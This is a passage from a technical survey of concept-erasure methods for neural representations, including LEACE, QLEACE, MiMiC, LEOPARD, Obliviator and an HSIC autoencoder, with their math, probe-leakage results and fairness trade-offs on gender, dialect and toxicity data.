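S appears on both sides of the equation, so they solve it with a fixed-point algorithm from 2016. The algorithm starts with a guess for S and, for each class, computes the matrix that would map a cloud with that covariance onto the class. It then averages these matrices, applies the average to the cloud and uses the resulting covariance as the next guess. When the average is the identity matrix, the guess satisfies the equation.

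In one dimension, the equation sets the target standard deviation to the weighted average of the class standard deviations. If two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the target is 1.5. QLEACE multiplies deviations from the mean by 1.5 in the first class and by 0.75 in the second. If the class means are already equal, the average squared change is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for stretching the first class to a standard deviation of 2 and leaving the second alone.

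For a binary label and data of any dimension, QLEACE moves each point part of the way along a straight line towards where an optimal map onto the other class's mean and covariance would put it. If the two classes are equally common, each point moves halfway.

### Classes with different shapes

If both classes are Gaussian, QLEACE makes their distributions identical, because a mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian. No probe can then do better than guessing the majority class.

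Classes with other shapes can remain distinguishable. In the earlier example of surgeons and nurses, the women form two clusters at opposite ends of one diagonal, and the men do the same on the other. Each gender has a standard deviation of 1.5 along its own diagonal and 0.5 across it, so the target standard deviation is 1 in both directions. QLEACE shrinks each gender's data by a third along its diagonal and doubles the width across it. Both genders then have uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, but each still has two clusters on its own diagonal. The best probe's accuracy falls from 95.6 percent to about 74 percent. When the signal is a hidden product of three coordinates, the means and covariances are already equal, so QLEACE changes nothing and a cubic probe is still always right.

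*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* accordingly treats matching the entire class distributions as a much stronger requirement than matching their means and variances.

### How the maps can add label information

LEACE applies the same function to every representation, but QLEACE uses a different map for each class. Anyone applying QLEACE must therefore know the label of every example, including new ones. For example, a company that wants to erase gender from job applications would first have to ask for each applicant's gender or guess it.

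The class-specific maps can also add information about the label to the data, because they take the label as an input. The oracle variant of LEACE from EleutherAI can do the same. The data processing inequality rules this out only for functions of the representation alone.

For example, suppose a pixel is white, with value 1, in 40 percent of cat pictures and 60 percent of dog pictures, and black, with value 0, in the rest. If cats and dogs are equally common, the best guess from this pixel is right 60 percent of the time. The variance is 0.24 in both classes, so QLEACE only has to equalise the means, which it does by adding 0.1 to the pixel in cat pictures and subtracting 0.1 in dog pictures. Both classes now have mean 0.5 and variance 0.24. But the pixel is now 0.1 or 1.1 in cat pictures and −0.1 or 0.9 in dog pictures, so its value identifies the animal every time. A cubic probe can classify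 every picture correctly, since x(x − ½)(x − 1) is positive for every cat picture and negative for every dog picture.

Quirke and Belrose describe the same problem geometrically. Pixel values have a fixed range, so all images lie inside one high-dimensional cube. Each class's map turns that cube into a slanted box with its own shape and position, and a sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise the boxes.

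### A label-free projection

An eraser can avoid adding information by applying the same linear map to every class. For a binary label with covariance difference D, a matrix A equalises the covariances if ADAᵀ = 0. The zero matrix satisfies this condition but destroys all the information. If D has p positive and q negative eigenvalues in d dimensions, an exact solution can keep at most d − max(p, q) dimensions.

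For the two coordinates with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, D has one eigenvalue of each sign, so an eraser can keep one dimension. It can keep the first coordinate, for example, because that coordinate has the same distribution for both genders. If all 768 eigenvalues were nonzero, an eraser could keep at most 384 dimensions if the signs were evenly split, and none if women had the larger variance in every direction.

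Quirke and Belrose therefore settle for an approximation, which they call ALF-QLEACE. After applying LEACE, it repeatedly projects out the single direction in which some class covariance differs most from the average class covariance. In the paper's example picture of a ship, this removed 15 directions. Covariance differences in the remaining directions survive, as do differences in higher moments.

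### Optimising the data directly

The other alternative uses an optimisation algorithm, rather than a map, to adjust the pixel values of the original images. The algorithm reduces three quantities: the squared differences between the class means and the overall mean, those between the class covariances and the overall covariance, and the squared distance from the original images. Quirke and Belrose tuned the weights on these quantities until almost no quadratic signal remained. They also kept every pixel within its valid range, so the edited images don't fall into class-specific boxes.

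People can still easily recognise the edited images, whereas QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE make them harder to recognise. But the method produces only an edited dataset, not a function for editing new examples. It also uses the labels to compute the class means and covariances, so in principle it could write label information into higher moments too, although Quirke and Belrose did not see this in their experiments.

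### Description length after quadratic erasure

The experiments tested how hard it is for networks to learn the class of an image after that class has been erased. They used CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), CIFARNet (a related dataset) and photographs of house numbers. A perfect eraser would have left the networks with nothing to learn.

Quirke and Belrose used description length, which Iskander and colleagues had used for gender in biographies, to measure how hard the label is to learn. They computed it as the area under the curve of cross-entropy on validation images against the amount of training data. A successful eraser should increase the description length, because the network then needs more examples to learn the label.

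The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with each pixel coordinate rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. LeNet and ConvNeXt V2 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and Swin V2 is a transformer for images.

| Network | No erasure | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Direct optimisation | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
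| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE raised the description length for every architecture, although the rise for ConvNeXt, 0.11, is smaller than the reported spread of 0.15. QLEACE slowed the MLP's learning much more than LEACE did, which suggests that the MLP had been relying on covariance differences. But QLEACE cut ConvNeXt's description length to a third of its original value, because the network learned the signal that the class-specific maps put into the images. The validation images must also have gone through the map for their own class, or that signal would not have helped on them.

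Quirke and Belrose call this effect "backfiring". At first, ConvNeXt and Swin learned more slowly after QLEACE than after any other eraser. After about 16 passes through the training data, their loss suddenly dropped and ended up lower than on unedited images. Stopping after ten passes would have made QLEACE look like the most effective eraser.

The effect also occurred in simpler networks. MLPs did not show it on CIFAR-10, but every MLP with two or three layers did on CIFARNet.

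The direct optimisation raised the description length in all four architectures. For the MLP, the increase was smaller than with QLEACE, which may mean that some quadratic signal remained. ALF-QLEACE had surprisingly little effect, and networks often learned faster after it than after LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suggested that removing the highest-variance directions partly normalises the data, which helps training. If so, rescaling the pixels first should have removed the advantage. It did for the MLP and LeNet but not for ConvNeXt or Swin, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic erasers but consider LEACE reliable for making a concept harder to learn.

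### From pixels to language models

These results don't apply directly to language models. Class-specific maps leave an obvious trace in pixels, which take 256 possible values within a fixed range, whereas the numbers in a language model's representation are close to continuous and have no fixed range. ConvNeXt's filters can also exploit relationships between neighbouring pixels, but the coordinates of a representation have no spatial order. Researchers usually probe representations with MLPs, which were less prone to backfiring.

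However, BERT's last layer ends with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector so that its coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned constants. This puts all the representations on the surface of a single ellipsoid. QLEACE moves the women's representations to one ellipsoid and the men's to another. A quadratic function q that is zero on the women's ellipsoid must also average zero over the men, because QLEACE has made the means and covariances equal. But q², which has degree four, is zero for every woman and positive for almost every man. A fourth-degree probe could therefore in principle recover gender almost perfectly, even if gender was only weakly present before erasure. It is unclear whether an ordinary MLP probe would learn to do this, and no one seems to have published a test of QLEACE on BERT.

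EleutherAI suspects that its oracle variant is most useful for editing the activations of a frozen model, which can't adapt to the traces the edit leaves. The same reasoning would apply to QLEACE. But a new probe can adapt to those traces, so it might still recover the concept even if a frozen model fails to use it.

Among these sources, the only trial of a QLEACE-like edit on a language model is informal. In a comment on the LessWrong post *discovering concept editing algorithms with llm agents*, a reader described removing mean differences between structural classes from ESM-2, a protein language model. A further edit inspired by QLEACE lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acids by 2 percent. The reader took this to mean that the model also used the shapes of the class distributions, though a drop this small could have other causes.

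### Moving one class onto the other

Researchers have tested a close relative of QLEACE more thoroughly on language models. In *Representation Surgery* (2024), Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues left one class unchanged and mapped the other onto its mean and covariance, using QLEACE's formula with the unchanged class's covariance as S. They call the method MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals", because it uses the representation of a man's biography to estimate what the representation would be if the subject were a woman. When the classes are equally common, the mean squared distance that MiMiC moves points is twice that of QLEACE, because MiMiC moves half the points the whole distance and QLEACE moves all of them halfway.

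They applied it to *Bias in Bios*. To decide which representations to move, they trained an MLP to predict gender and moved those it classified as male. The MLP was right for 96.8 percent of the development biographies. Using its predictions solves the problem of missing labels. It also makes the whole procedure a function of the representation alone, so the procedure cannot add gender information to new biographies. However, the means and covariances match only approximately, because the MLP misclassifies some biographies.

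They then trained a logistic regression to predict occupation. For each of the 28 occupations, they measured the gap between the percentages of women and men in it whom the model classified correctly, then took the root mean square of these gaps. Each cell gives the result in percentage points, followed by the model's accuracy in percent.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Matching means | Matching means and covariances |
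|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15.5; 79.9 | 13.7; 79.7 | 14.1; 79.7 | 9.3; 78.5 |
| GPT-2 | 16.8; 67.6 | 9.3; 67.0 | 9.4; 67.0 | 7.0; 66.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.3; 78.6 | 13.3; 79.5 | 13.9; 79.7 | 8.5; 78.3 |

Matching the covariances reduced the gap further in all three models and lowered accuracy by about one point compared with matching the means alone. For BERT, the resulting gap is close to the 9.9 points that Iskander and colleagues reached by repeatedly training MLPs.

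Equalising the covariances can help even when the classifier is linear. As in the earlier hiring example, women and men can have the same average score while different shares of them pass a threshold. Equal covariances give the two groups' scores the same variance, which removes one source of this difference.

### Neighbours are not a probe

Singh and colleagues also examined whether biographies of the same gender still cluster together. The average squared distance between two independent points depends only on the means and covariances of their classes. Once these match, two women are on average as far apart as a woman and a man, whatever the shape of the classes. Singh and colleagues note that this average is a poor guide to small neighbourhoods, so they checked those directly. For 1,000 random biographies, about 52 percent of the 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender, which is roughly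 what one would expect by chance, since 52 percent of the biographies are of men. Matching only the means left more clustering.

This is evidence against the kind of local grouping that survived INLP on word vectors. But an MLP might still recover gender, because it can combine weak differences across many directions that hardly affect which points are closest. Singh and colleagues did not train a new gender probe on the matched representations, so the leakage that remains after covariance matching is unknown.

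### Dialect and toxicity

Matching covariances did not always help. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets from Llama 2 representations while reducing differences between African American and Standard American English. They varied the share of African American English tweets with positive sentiment from 50 to 95 percent, keeping sentiment and dialect balanced overall. At 95 percent, matching only the means reduced the gap between dialects from 19.3 to 6.9 points, while matching both means and covariances reduced it to 8.6.

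In the paper's full results, either method reduced the accuracy of sentiment prediction in this setting from 90.7 to 64.7 percent. When dialect and sentiment are so closely linked, an edit that makes the dialects look alike also removes much of what distinguishes positive from negative tweets. Part of the original accuracy presumably came from using dialect as a shortcut.

The third experiment edited the hidden states of GPT-2 Large as it generated text, moving those associated with toxic language towards those associated with other text. The share of completions rated toxic fell from 25 to 16 percent when only the means matched, and to 9 percent when the covariances matched too. The text became somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts it, rose from 24.7 to 30.7.

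Here Singh and colleagues moved a hidden state only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. Moving every state cut the toxic share to 3 percent but raised GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.6 to 54.0. Moving only the selected states raised it to 24.2. A map designed for one class can therefore do serious damage when applied to both.

### Later uses of the same map

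Later work has mostly used the map to change a model's behaviour rather than to hide a label from a probe. *SAKE* (2025) edits facts in a language model by mapping the last hidden state for one set of prompts onto the distribution for another. *From Suppression to Repair* (2026) uses the map to make models that describe images hallucinate fewer objects, by moving representations linked to hallucination onto those linked to faithful descriptions.

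The formula for Aᵢ contains the inverse square root of a class covariance, so small errors in directions with little variance can have large effects. The second application, *From Suppression to Repair*, also addresses this problem. It first restricts the map to a small subspace and then uses shrinkage, which replaces each estimated covariance with a weighted average of itself and a covariance that has the same total variance spread equally across all directions. This makes the map more stable, but the map then matches the adjusted covariances instead of those in the data. An eraser that used shrinkage would therefore leave a small covariance difference that a quadratic probe could detect.

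Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, showed the effect of the map by turning edited representations back into text. They encoded biographies with GTR-base, a model that turns a passage into a single vector, and trained a second model to reconstruct the passage from the vector. They applied MiMiC to the vectors before reconstruction, then asked five English speakers to judge the gender of the person described. The annotators read 82 percent of the biographies edited from female to male as male, compared with 3 percent of the originals. In the other direction, they read 86 percent as female, compared with 10 percent of the originals.

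LEACE had a less predictable effect. After it edited women's biographies, annotators read 66 percent of the reconstructed texts as male, 26 percent as female and 8 percent as unclear. The reconstruction model usually has to produce a pronoun, so a gendered text does not necessarily mean that the edited vector still contained information about gender.

The reconstruction model is nonlinear, and it usually produced the intended gender from vectors edited with MiMiC. But it was trained on unedited vectors, never on edited ones with their original labels. A probe trained on such examples could learn to use any traces of the original gender that the map leaves. These results therefore show that the edit changes the gender an existing model predicts, but they don't show that the original gender is unrecoverable.

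## Erasers built to resist nonlinear probes

QLEACE and MiMiC match the class means and covariances, but the class distributions can still differ in shape. Newer erasers try to make the entire distributions the same, so that no probe could do better than guessing the majority class.

### Independence as the target

A representation and a label are *statistically independent* if the representation has the same distribution in every class. For gender, this means that any region of the space contains the same share of the women's representations as of the men's. The representation then contains no information about the person's gender, so even a probe with unlimited training data can't recover it.

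Matching a few more moments does not achieve this. As the hidden-product example showed, classes can agree on all moments below any chosen order and still be perfectly separable. Even agreement on every moment is not always enough. Suppose x = eᴺ, where N follows the standard normal distribution, and the density of x is multiplied by 1 + sin(2π log x) in one class and by 1 − sin(2π log x) in the other. The average of xⁿ sin(2π log x) is zero for every whole number n, so all the moments agree. But a probe that checks the sign of the sine is right 82 percent of the time. This example depends on the distribution having a very long tail. In a bounded region, such as the ellipsoid that contains BERT's vectors, the moments together determine the distribution, but there are infinitely many to match.

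### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

An eraser therefore needs a measure of dependence that covers all moments at once. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) generalises the covariance between representation and label, which LEACE sets to zero. It replaces the representation x with a kernel's features φ(x) and the label z with features ψ(z), then adds up the squares of all the covariances between them:

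HSIC = ‖E[(φ(X) − Eφ(X))(ψ(Z) − Eψ(Z))ᵀ]‖².

The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, but estimating HSIC from n examples takes only two n × n matrices. K contains the similarities k(xᵢ, xⱼ) between representations. L contains the similarities between labels, for instance 1 if two examples have the same label and 0 if not. The estimate in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* is

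(1/n²) · trace(KHLH), with H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ,

where 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying L by H on both sides subtracts its row and column averages. The trace then adds up the products of corresponding entries of K and the centred L, so the estimate is large when examples with the same label tend to have similar representations.

For a binary label, with p the share of class 1, this choice of L gives

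HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² · ‖m₁ − m₀‖²,

where m₁ and m₀ are the class averages of φ(x). The distance ‖m₁ − m₀‖ is called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). With the quadratic kernel (1 + xᵀy)², it is zero whenever the class means and covariances agree. With the Gaussian kernel, its square is a weighted average, over all frequency vectors ω, of the squared difference between the classes' averages of exp(iωᵀx). These averages determine a distribution completely, and every frequency has a positive weight. The distance can therefore be zero only if the two distributions are identical, which for a binary label means independence.

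The squared distance can be positive but very small. For the hidden product of three coordinates, it is (1 − q)³/2, where q = exp(−2/σ²) and σ is the kernel's width. This gives 0.32 for σ = 1 and 0.000004 for σ = 10, although a cubic probe classifies every example correctly in both cases.

### LEOPARD: projecting until the distributions match

*TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to defeat nonlinear probes. It split the final representations of several language models into 20 components, measured how strongly each one affected predictions of gender and of occupation, and deleted those that mattered much more for gender. Jourdan and colleagues argued that no model could recover what they had deleted. That is true of the deleted components, but the remaining ones can also contain gender information, and the researchers acknowledge that some components mix gender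 with occupation.

LEOPARD, the eraser that Antoine Saillenfest and Pirmin Lemberger introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, chooses the deleted directions by measuring the distributions themselves. It looks for an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r of the d dimensions, where the r columns of U should be perpendicular and have length 1. Gradient descent adjusts U to reduce

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²,

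where the first term keeps UUᵀ close to a projection and the second measures how much the classes still differ after it. The kernel is a sum of five Gaussians of different widths. After training, an eigendecomposition of UUᵀ supplies the nearest exact projection. LEOPARD applies the same linear map to every example, so it needs no labels for new data and cannot add label information.

Reducing the MMD does not guarantee exactly equal means, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also tried applying LEACE first. The table gives their results for an MLP probe on frozen BERT representations of biographies, where the majority baseline for gender is 53.5 percent. FaRM and KRaM are earlier erasers that train a neural network to spread out the representations within each class.

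| Eraser | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 767 | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD | 50 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7 | 70.1 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 200 | 57.3 | 68.1 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

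LEACE, the only linear eraser in the comparison, lowered the MLP's accuracy by less than one point when used alone. The comparison leaves out INLP and RLACE. Using LEACE before LEOPARD made gender much harder for the probe to identify than using LEOPARD alone. At about 68 percent occupation accuracy, the probe identified gender in 57.3 percent of biographies with LEACE and in 69.0 percent without it.

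Getting within three points of the baseline required deleting 618 of the 768 dimensions. As with the covariance difference, a projection has to delete many dimensions when the classes differ along many directions. When milder erasure is enough, a nonlinear eraser such as IGBP may do less damage to other information, since it barely lowered occupation accuracy.

Saillenfest and Lemberger found a similar limit on tweets, where a probe identified the writer's dialect with 88.0 percent accuracy before erasure and 84.5 percent after LEACE. Adding LEOPARD and keeping 15 of 300 dimensions reduced dialect accuracy to 57.2 percent, against a baseline of 50, but also lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8 to 70.2 percent. FaRM and KRaM did better on both measures, with 53.7 percent for dialect and 73.9 percent for sentiment.

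FaRM also ranks above LEOPARD with 150 dimensions in description length on the biographies, at 237 kilobits compared with 192, but this ranking mostly reflects how badly the probe overfitted. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured description length on 100,000 labels, so both figures exceed one bit per label, which means the probe's predictions were worse than none.

### Obliviator: an encoder and an eigenvalue problem

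Obliviator replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks and alternates between two steps. Akbari and colleagues distinguish it from kernelized concept erasure, which protects only against linear probes in one kernel's feature space.

In the encoder step, an MLP with 256 hidden units turns the current representation into a new one, z. Training reduces the HSIC between z and the concept label. A constant z would make this HSIC zero, so the loss also rewards a high HSIC between z and the original representation, and between z and the encoder's input. If task labels such as occupation are available, a "supervised" version also rewards dependence between z and those labels.

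The eigenvalue step then looks for functions of z that carry as much useful information as possible without carrying the concept. It works in a kernel's feature space and allows only directions with zero covariance with the concept label on the training data. If the columns of Q span those directions, the functions come from the leading eigenvectors of

Qᵀ(CᵢᵀCᵢ + τₓCₓᵀCₓ + τᵧCᵧᵀCᵧ)Q,

where Cᵢ, Cₓ and Cᵧ are the covariances of z's features with those of the encoder's input, the original representation and the task label, and the τ's are weights. The values of these functions become the next encoder's input. This step makes task information easier for the next encoder to keep. When Akbari and colleagues used a single encoder without it, gender accuracy fell at first but then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

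The final representation can be very small. In one run on fine-tuned BERT, each biography was represented by three numbers when accuracy at predicting gender had fallen to about 60 percent. A classifier could still predict occupation from those numbers with about 85 percent accuracy.

To measure leakage, Akbari and colleagues trained three MLPs and seven Gaussian SVMs and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. Obliviator reduced this accuracy to chance on biographies and on two sets of tweets, one labelled for sentiment and the other for whether the tweet mentions another user. With the best earlier method, using fine-tuned BERT and task labels, accuracy remained 14 points above chance on biographies, 13 on the sentiment tweets and 12 on the mention tweets. With frozen BERT and no task labels, the gaps were 8, 9 and 12 points.

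The paper's fairness results cast some doubt on whether erasure was complete for the biographies. After erasure from frozen BERT, a classifier still assigned women and men to each occupation at rates that differed by 1.47 percentage points on average, compared with 2.04 before. Across 28 occupations, these differences add up enough that guessing gender from the predicted occupation alone would be right at least 57 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 53.7 percent. Either these figures come from a stage before full erasure or the probes missed some of the signal. Avitan and colleagues retested Obliviator for *MANCE* and also found some leakage when they limited the damage to other information.

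### An autoencoder that receives the label

The eraser that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026 has a simpler objective. An encoder compresses the representation x into a code z of 512 numbers. A decoder receives both z and the concept label c and tries to reconstruct x. Training reduces

‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c),

averaged over the examples. Because the decoder already has the label, the code doesn't need to contain it. After training, the user discards the decoder and keeps only z, so new examples need no labels.

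The choice of reconstruction as the first term has a justification in information theory. The encoder computes z from x alone, so the information that z carries about x equals the information it carries about x and c together. By the chain rule, this is I(Z; C) + I(X; Z | C). If the code is independent of the label, the first part is zero, and

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The data determine H(X | C), so the code preserves the most information when x is as predictable as possible from z and c. Obliviator tries to preserve information by keeping the HSIC between old and new representations high, but a higher HSIC does not always mean that more information is preserved. Multiplying a code by a small number changes no information but can bring its HSIC close to zero. Obliviator normalises its codes, which prevents this failure but does not make HSIC equivalent to the amount of information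 preserved.

On frozen BERT biographies, the code kept occupation accuracy at about 74 percent when gender accuracy was about 56 percent. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator kept occupation accuracy at about 56 percent without occupation labels and 61 percent with them. Simai and colleagues tried three more families of probe. Each cell gives the concept accuracy and then the task accuracy, in percent.

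| Probe | Biographies: gender; occupation | Tweets: race; mention | Tweets: race; sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with four layers | 55.6; 73.3 | 52.9; 69.1 | 64.1; 67.2 |
| Gaussian SVM | 54.3; 75.4 | 56.0; 70.7 | 63.8; 65.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8; 74.8 | 57.3; 70.3 | 62.4; 62.1 |
| Majority baseline for the concept | 53.7 | 50.1 | 63.1 |

Gender leakage on the biographies ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 points. On the mention tweets, a nearest-neighbour classifier detected 7.2 points of leakage and the MLP only 2.8, so testing with MLPs alone would have missed more than half of it. The results may slightly overstate how well the erasers work, because Simai and colleagues trained each eraser five times and reported the run with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage.

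### Independence in a finite sample

HSIC guarantees independence only if its population value is exactly zero, but training reduces an estimate from a finite batch. In the hidden-product example with a kernel width of 10, chance differences between the classes in a sample of 10,000 would add about 0.000012 to the estimated squared distance, which is three times the true squared distance. An eraser could easily miss a signal that identifies the class of every example.

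Both Obliviator and the autoencoder also approximate the Gaussian kernel. Comparing every pair in a large batch takes a lot of computation, so they use sines and cosines at a few thousand randomly drawn frequencies. For any fixed draw, a value of zero means that those particular averages match, which is again a finite list of conditions. The approximation seems to matter little in practice. When Simai and colleagues trained with the exact kernel in matched settings, the difference between task accuracy and leakage changed by at most 1.9 points.

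They also tested independence on new tweets. They computed the HSIC between code and label, shuffled the labels 500 times, and rejected independence if the real value exceeded 95 percent of the shuffled ones. If code and label were independent, about one test in 20 would reject by chance. With 1,000 tweets per test, they rejected independence in none of the 20 tests. With 5,000, they rejected it in 13 of 20 tests on the mention tweets and 10 of 20 on the sentiment tweets. The codes therefore still depend on the label, but so weakly that detecting the dependence takes thousands of examples.

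Simai and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, then no other label-independent code computed from x contains more information about x. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach those conditions. Akbari and colleagues likewise describe guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

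### When gender and occupation are correlated

The theory behind the autoencoder also assumes that each representation comes from two independent sources, the concept and everything else. Occupation belongs to "everything else", but in *Bias in Bios* it correlates with gender. Jourdan and colleagues calculate that a person's gender can be guessed correctly from their true occupation 62 percent of the time. A representation that revealed every occupation perfectly would therefore also reveal something about gender.

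Simai and colleagues examined this problem in a simulation. They generated three hidden coordinates and a concept with four values, and varied how strongly the concept depended on the first coordinate. After erasure, the concept could be predicted only at chance at every level of dependence, and the second and third coordinates survived almost intact. The first coordinate became steadily harder to recover as this dependence increased.

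However, perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the code is useful for a task correlated with the erased concept. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, where 80 percent of the men are surgeons and 20 percent are nurses, and the proportions are reversed for the women. The code is 1 for male surgeons and female nurses, and 0 for everyone else. It equals 1 for 80 percent of each gender, so it is independent of gender, and a decoder that also knows the gender can recover the occupation exactly. Both of the theorem's conditions hold, yet the code alone predicts occupation no better than chance.

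A different independent output would do better by giving the true occupation for every man and relabelling a random three quarters of the female nurses as surgeons. Then 80 percent of each gender would be labelled as surgeons, and 70 percent of the labels would be correct, which is the highest accuracy possible under independence in this example. For the biographies, training evidently produced something more useful than the coin-flip code, but the theorem does not explain why.

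The same reasoning gives a rough limit for *Bias in Bios*. If 54 percent of the biographies are of men and occupation predicts gender 62 percent of the time, occupation predictions that are independent of gender can be right for at best between 84 and 92 percent of people. BERT's occupation classifier is about 80 percent accurate before erasure, already below that limit. The correlation between gender and occupation rules out perfect accuracy, but it does not by itself mean that erasing gender from BERT must reduce its accuracy.

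### What the lost task accuracy reveals

Different erasers produce very different losses on the same kind of representation, so the loss from any one eraser is at most an upper bound on the loss that erasure requires. It does not measure how closely the network has tied gender to occupation. For example, treating the loss from unsupervised Obliviator on frozen BERT as the necessary loss would overestimate it by at least 18 points.

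The loss also depends on the dataset used for erasure. Akbari and colleagues used the same DeepMoji network on sets of tweets with different associations between dialect and sentiment. When dialect and sentiment were balanced, reducing race accuracy to 55 percent lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.4 to 74.5 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80 percent of the sad ones in Standard American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4 to 57.8 percent.

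Akbari and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the trade-off indicates what a particular model has learned. Supervised Obliviator removed gender from the language model DeepSeek with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy, whereas the loss for BERT was much larger. The DeepSeek result shows that the data don't force a large loss. But the difference between the models may arise because Obliviator works better on DeepSeek's representations, rather than because gender and occupation are more closely tied in BERT. With the autoencoder, DeepSeek had the larger loss. Its occupation accuracy fell from 84.8 to 76.3 percent, while BERT's fell from 80.5 to about 74 percent, at similar levels of gender accuracy.

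A small loss also does not mean that a network stores the two properties separately. Suppose gender g and occupation h are independent, each equal to +1 or −1, and a network stores only g and the product g·h. A linear probe cannot recover occupation from these two coordinates. But a nonlinear encoder can multiply them to get g·g·h = h, which removes gender completely and keeps occupation intact.

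## What recovery means for the claim that a concept was removed

After LEACE, ordinary linear probes cannot recover gender from BERT's representations of biographies, but an MLP probe still can. Whether LEACE "removed" gender depends on whether the claim is about linear probes, a wider family of probes, the representation itself, or the model that uses it.

### Four claims

The most modest claim is linear guardedness, which concerns only linear predictors, so a nonlinear probe's success does not contradict it. If the class means are equal on the data used to fit the eraser, the claim holds for that data. Training a new linear probe can test whether it holds on other data.

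A researcher may instead claim that no probe from a stated family, such as MLPs of a given size, recovers the label. The evidence is usually that every probe trained from that family has failed. An MLP that recovers the label refutes a claim about MLPs, but not a claim about quadratic probes.

A stronger claim is that the representation is statistically independent of the label. A single probe that reliably beats the baseline on new data refutes this claim, but failed probes can't prove it, however many are tried. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues point out that a representation could, in the worst case, contain the label in an encrypted form that no feasible probe would find. They conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless its user knows in detail how the data were generated.

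The remaining claim is that the model does not use the concept. A model can use a concept only if its representations contain information about it, so showing that the representations are independent of the concept would prove this claim. If a nonlinear probe recovers the concept, the representations are not independent of it and the claim can't be proved this way, but the model may still not use the information the probe found.

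In a transformer, the argument from independence has to cover the vectors of all tokens (words and word pieces) together. Suppose one token's vector stores a coin flip a, equal to +1 or −1, and another's stores a·z, where z is the label. Each vector alone is independent of z, but the product of the two stored values is z, and attention multiplies the vectors of different tokens.

### Fairness depends on the next classifier

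An organisation that shares erased vectors may not control which classifier the recipients train on them. If the classifier is linear, LEACE's guarantee limits how well it can predict gender, as measured by loss, but the classifier's decisions can still differ between women and men.

Belrose and colleagues measured how much more often an occupation classifier recognised the true occupation of one gender than of the other. The gap fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points when they applied the original classifier to the erased vectors, but was 15.8 points when they refitted a linear classifier to the same vectors. Testing only the original classifier would therefore have overstated how much erasure reduced the gap. The guarantee does not limit this gap because it is measured within each occupation, where the mean vectors for women and men can still differ.

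LEACE offers no guarantee for nonlinear classifiers. In the tweet experiment from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, LEACE reduced the difference in predicted sentiment between the two dialects only from 0.26 to 0.17. FaRM, which brought dialect prediction close to chance, reduced it to 0.06. If recipients can choose their classifier, the organisation needs evidence from a wide range of nonlinear probes.

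### Amnesic probing

Interpretability researchers erase a concept for a different reason, which is to find out whether the original model was using it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that erases a property from a model's representations, continues the model's computation from the edited representations, and measures whether the model gets worse at its task.

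"Amnesic Probing" applied INLP to BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT then predicted the right word. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94 percent of the time before any erasure. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 62 percent. Removing the same number of random directions, 264, lowered it only to 90 percent, so the paper concluded that part of speech is important for word prediction.

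Erasing information about where phrases begin made almost no difference to BERT's word prediction, even though a linear probe could identify these positions with 85 percent accuracy before erasure, compared with a baseline of 59 percent. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this point in the network. They also warned that INLP removes only linear information, so any causal conclusion needs caution.

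### Collateral damage when behaviour changes

A fall in performance may come from damage to the representation rather than loss of the concept. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with three erasers. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy in percent after erasing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. Without erasure, accuracy was 94.1 percent.

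| Property erased | INLP | Mean Projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 8.7; 4.7 | 79.5; 94.0 | 86.8; 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6; 4.9 | 65.4; 93.9 | 71.0; 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0; 90.2 | 86.9; 94.1 | 90.2; 94.0 |

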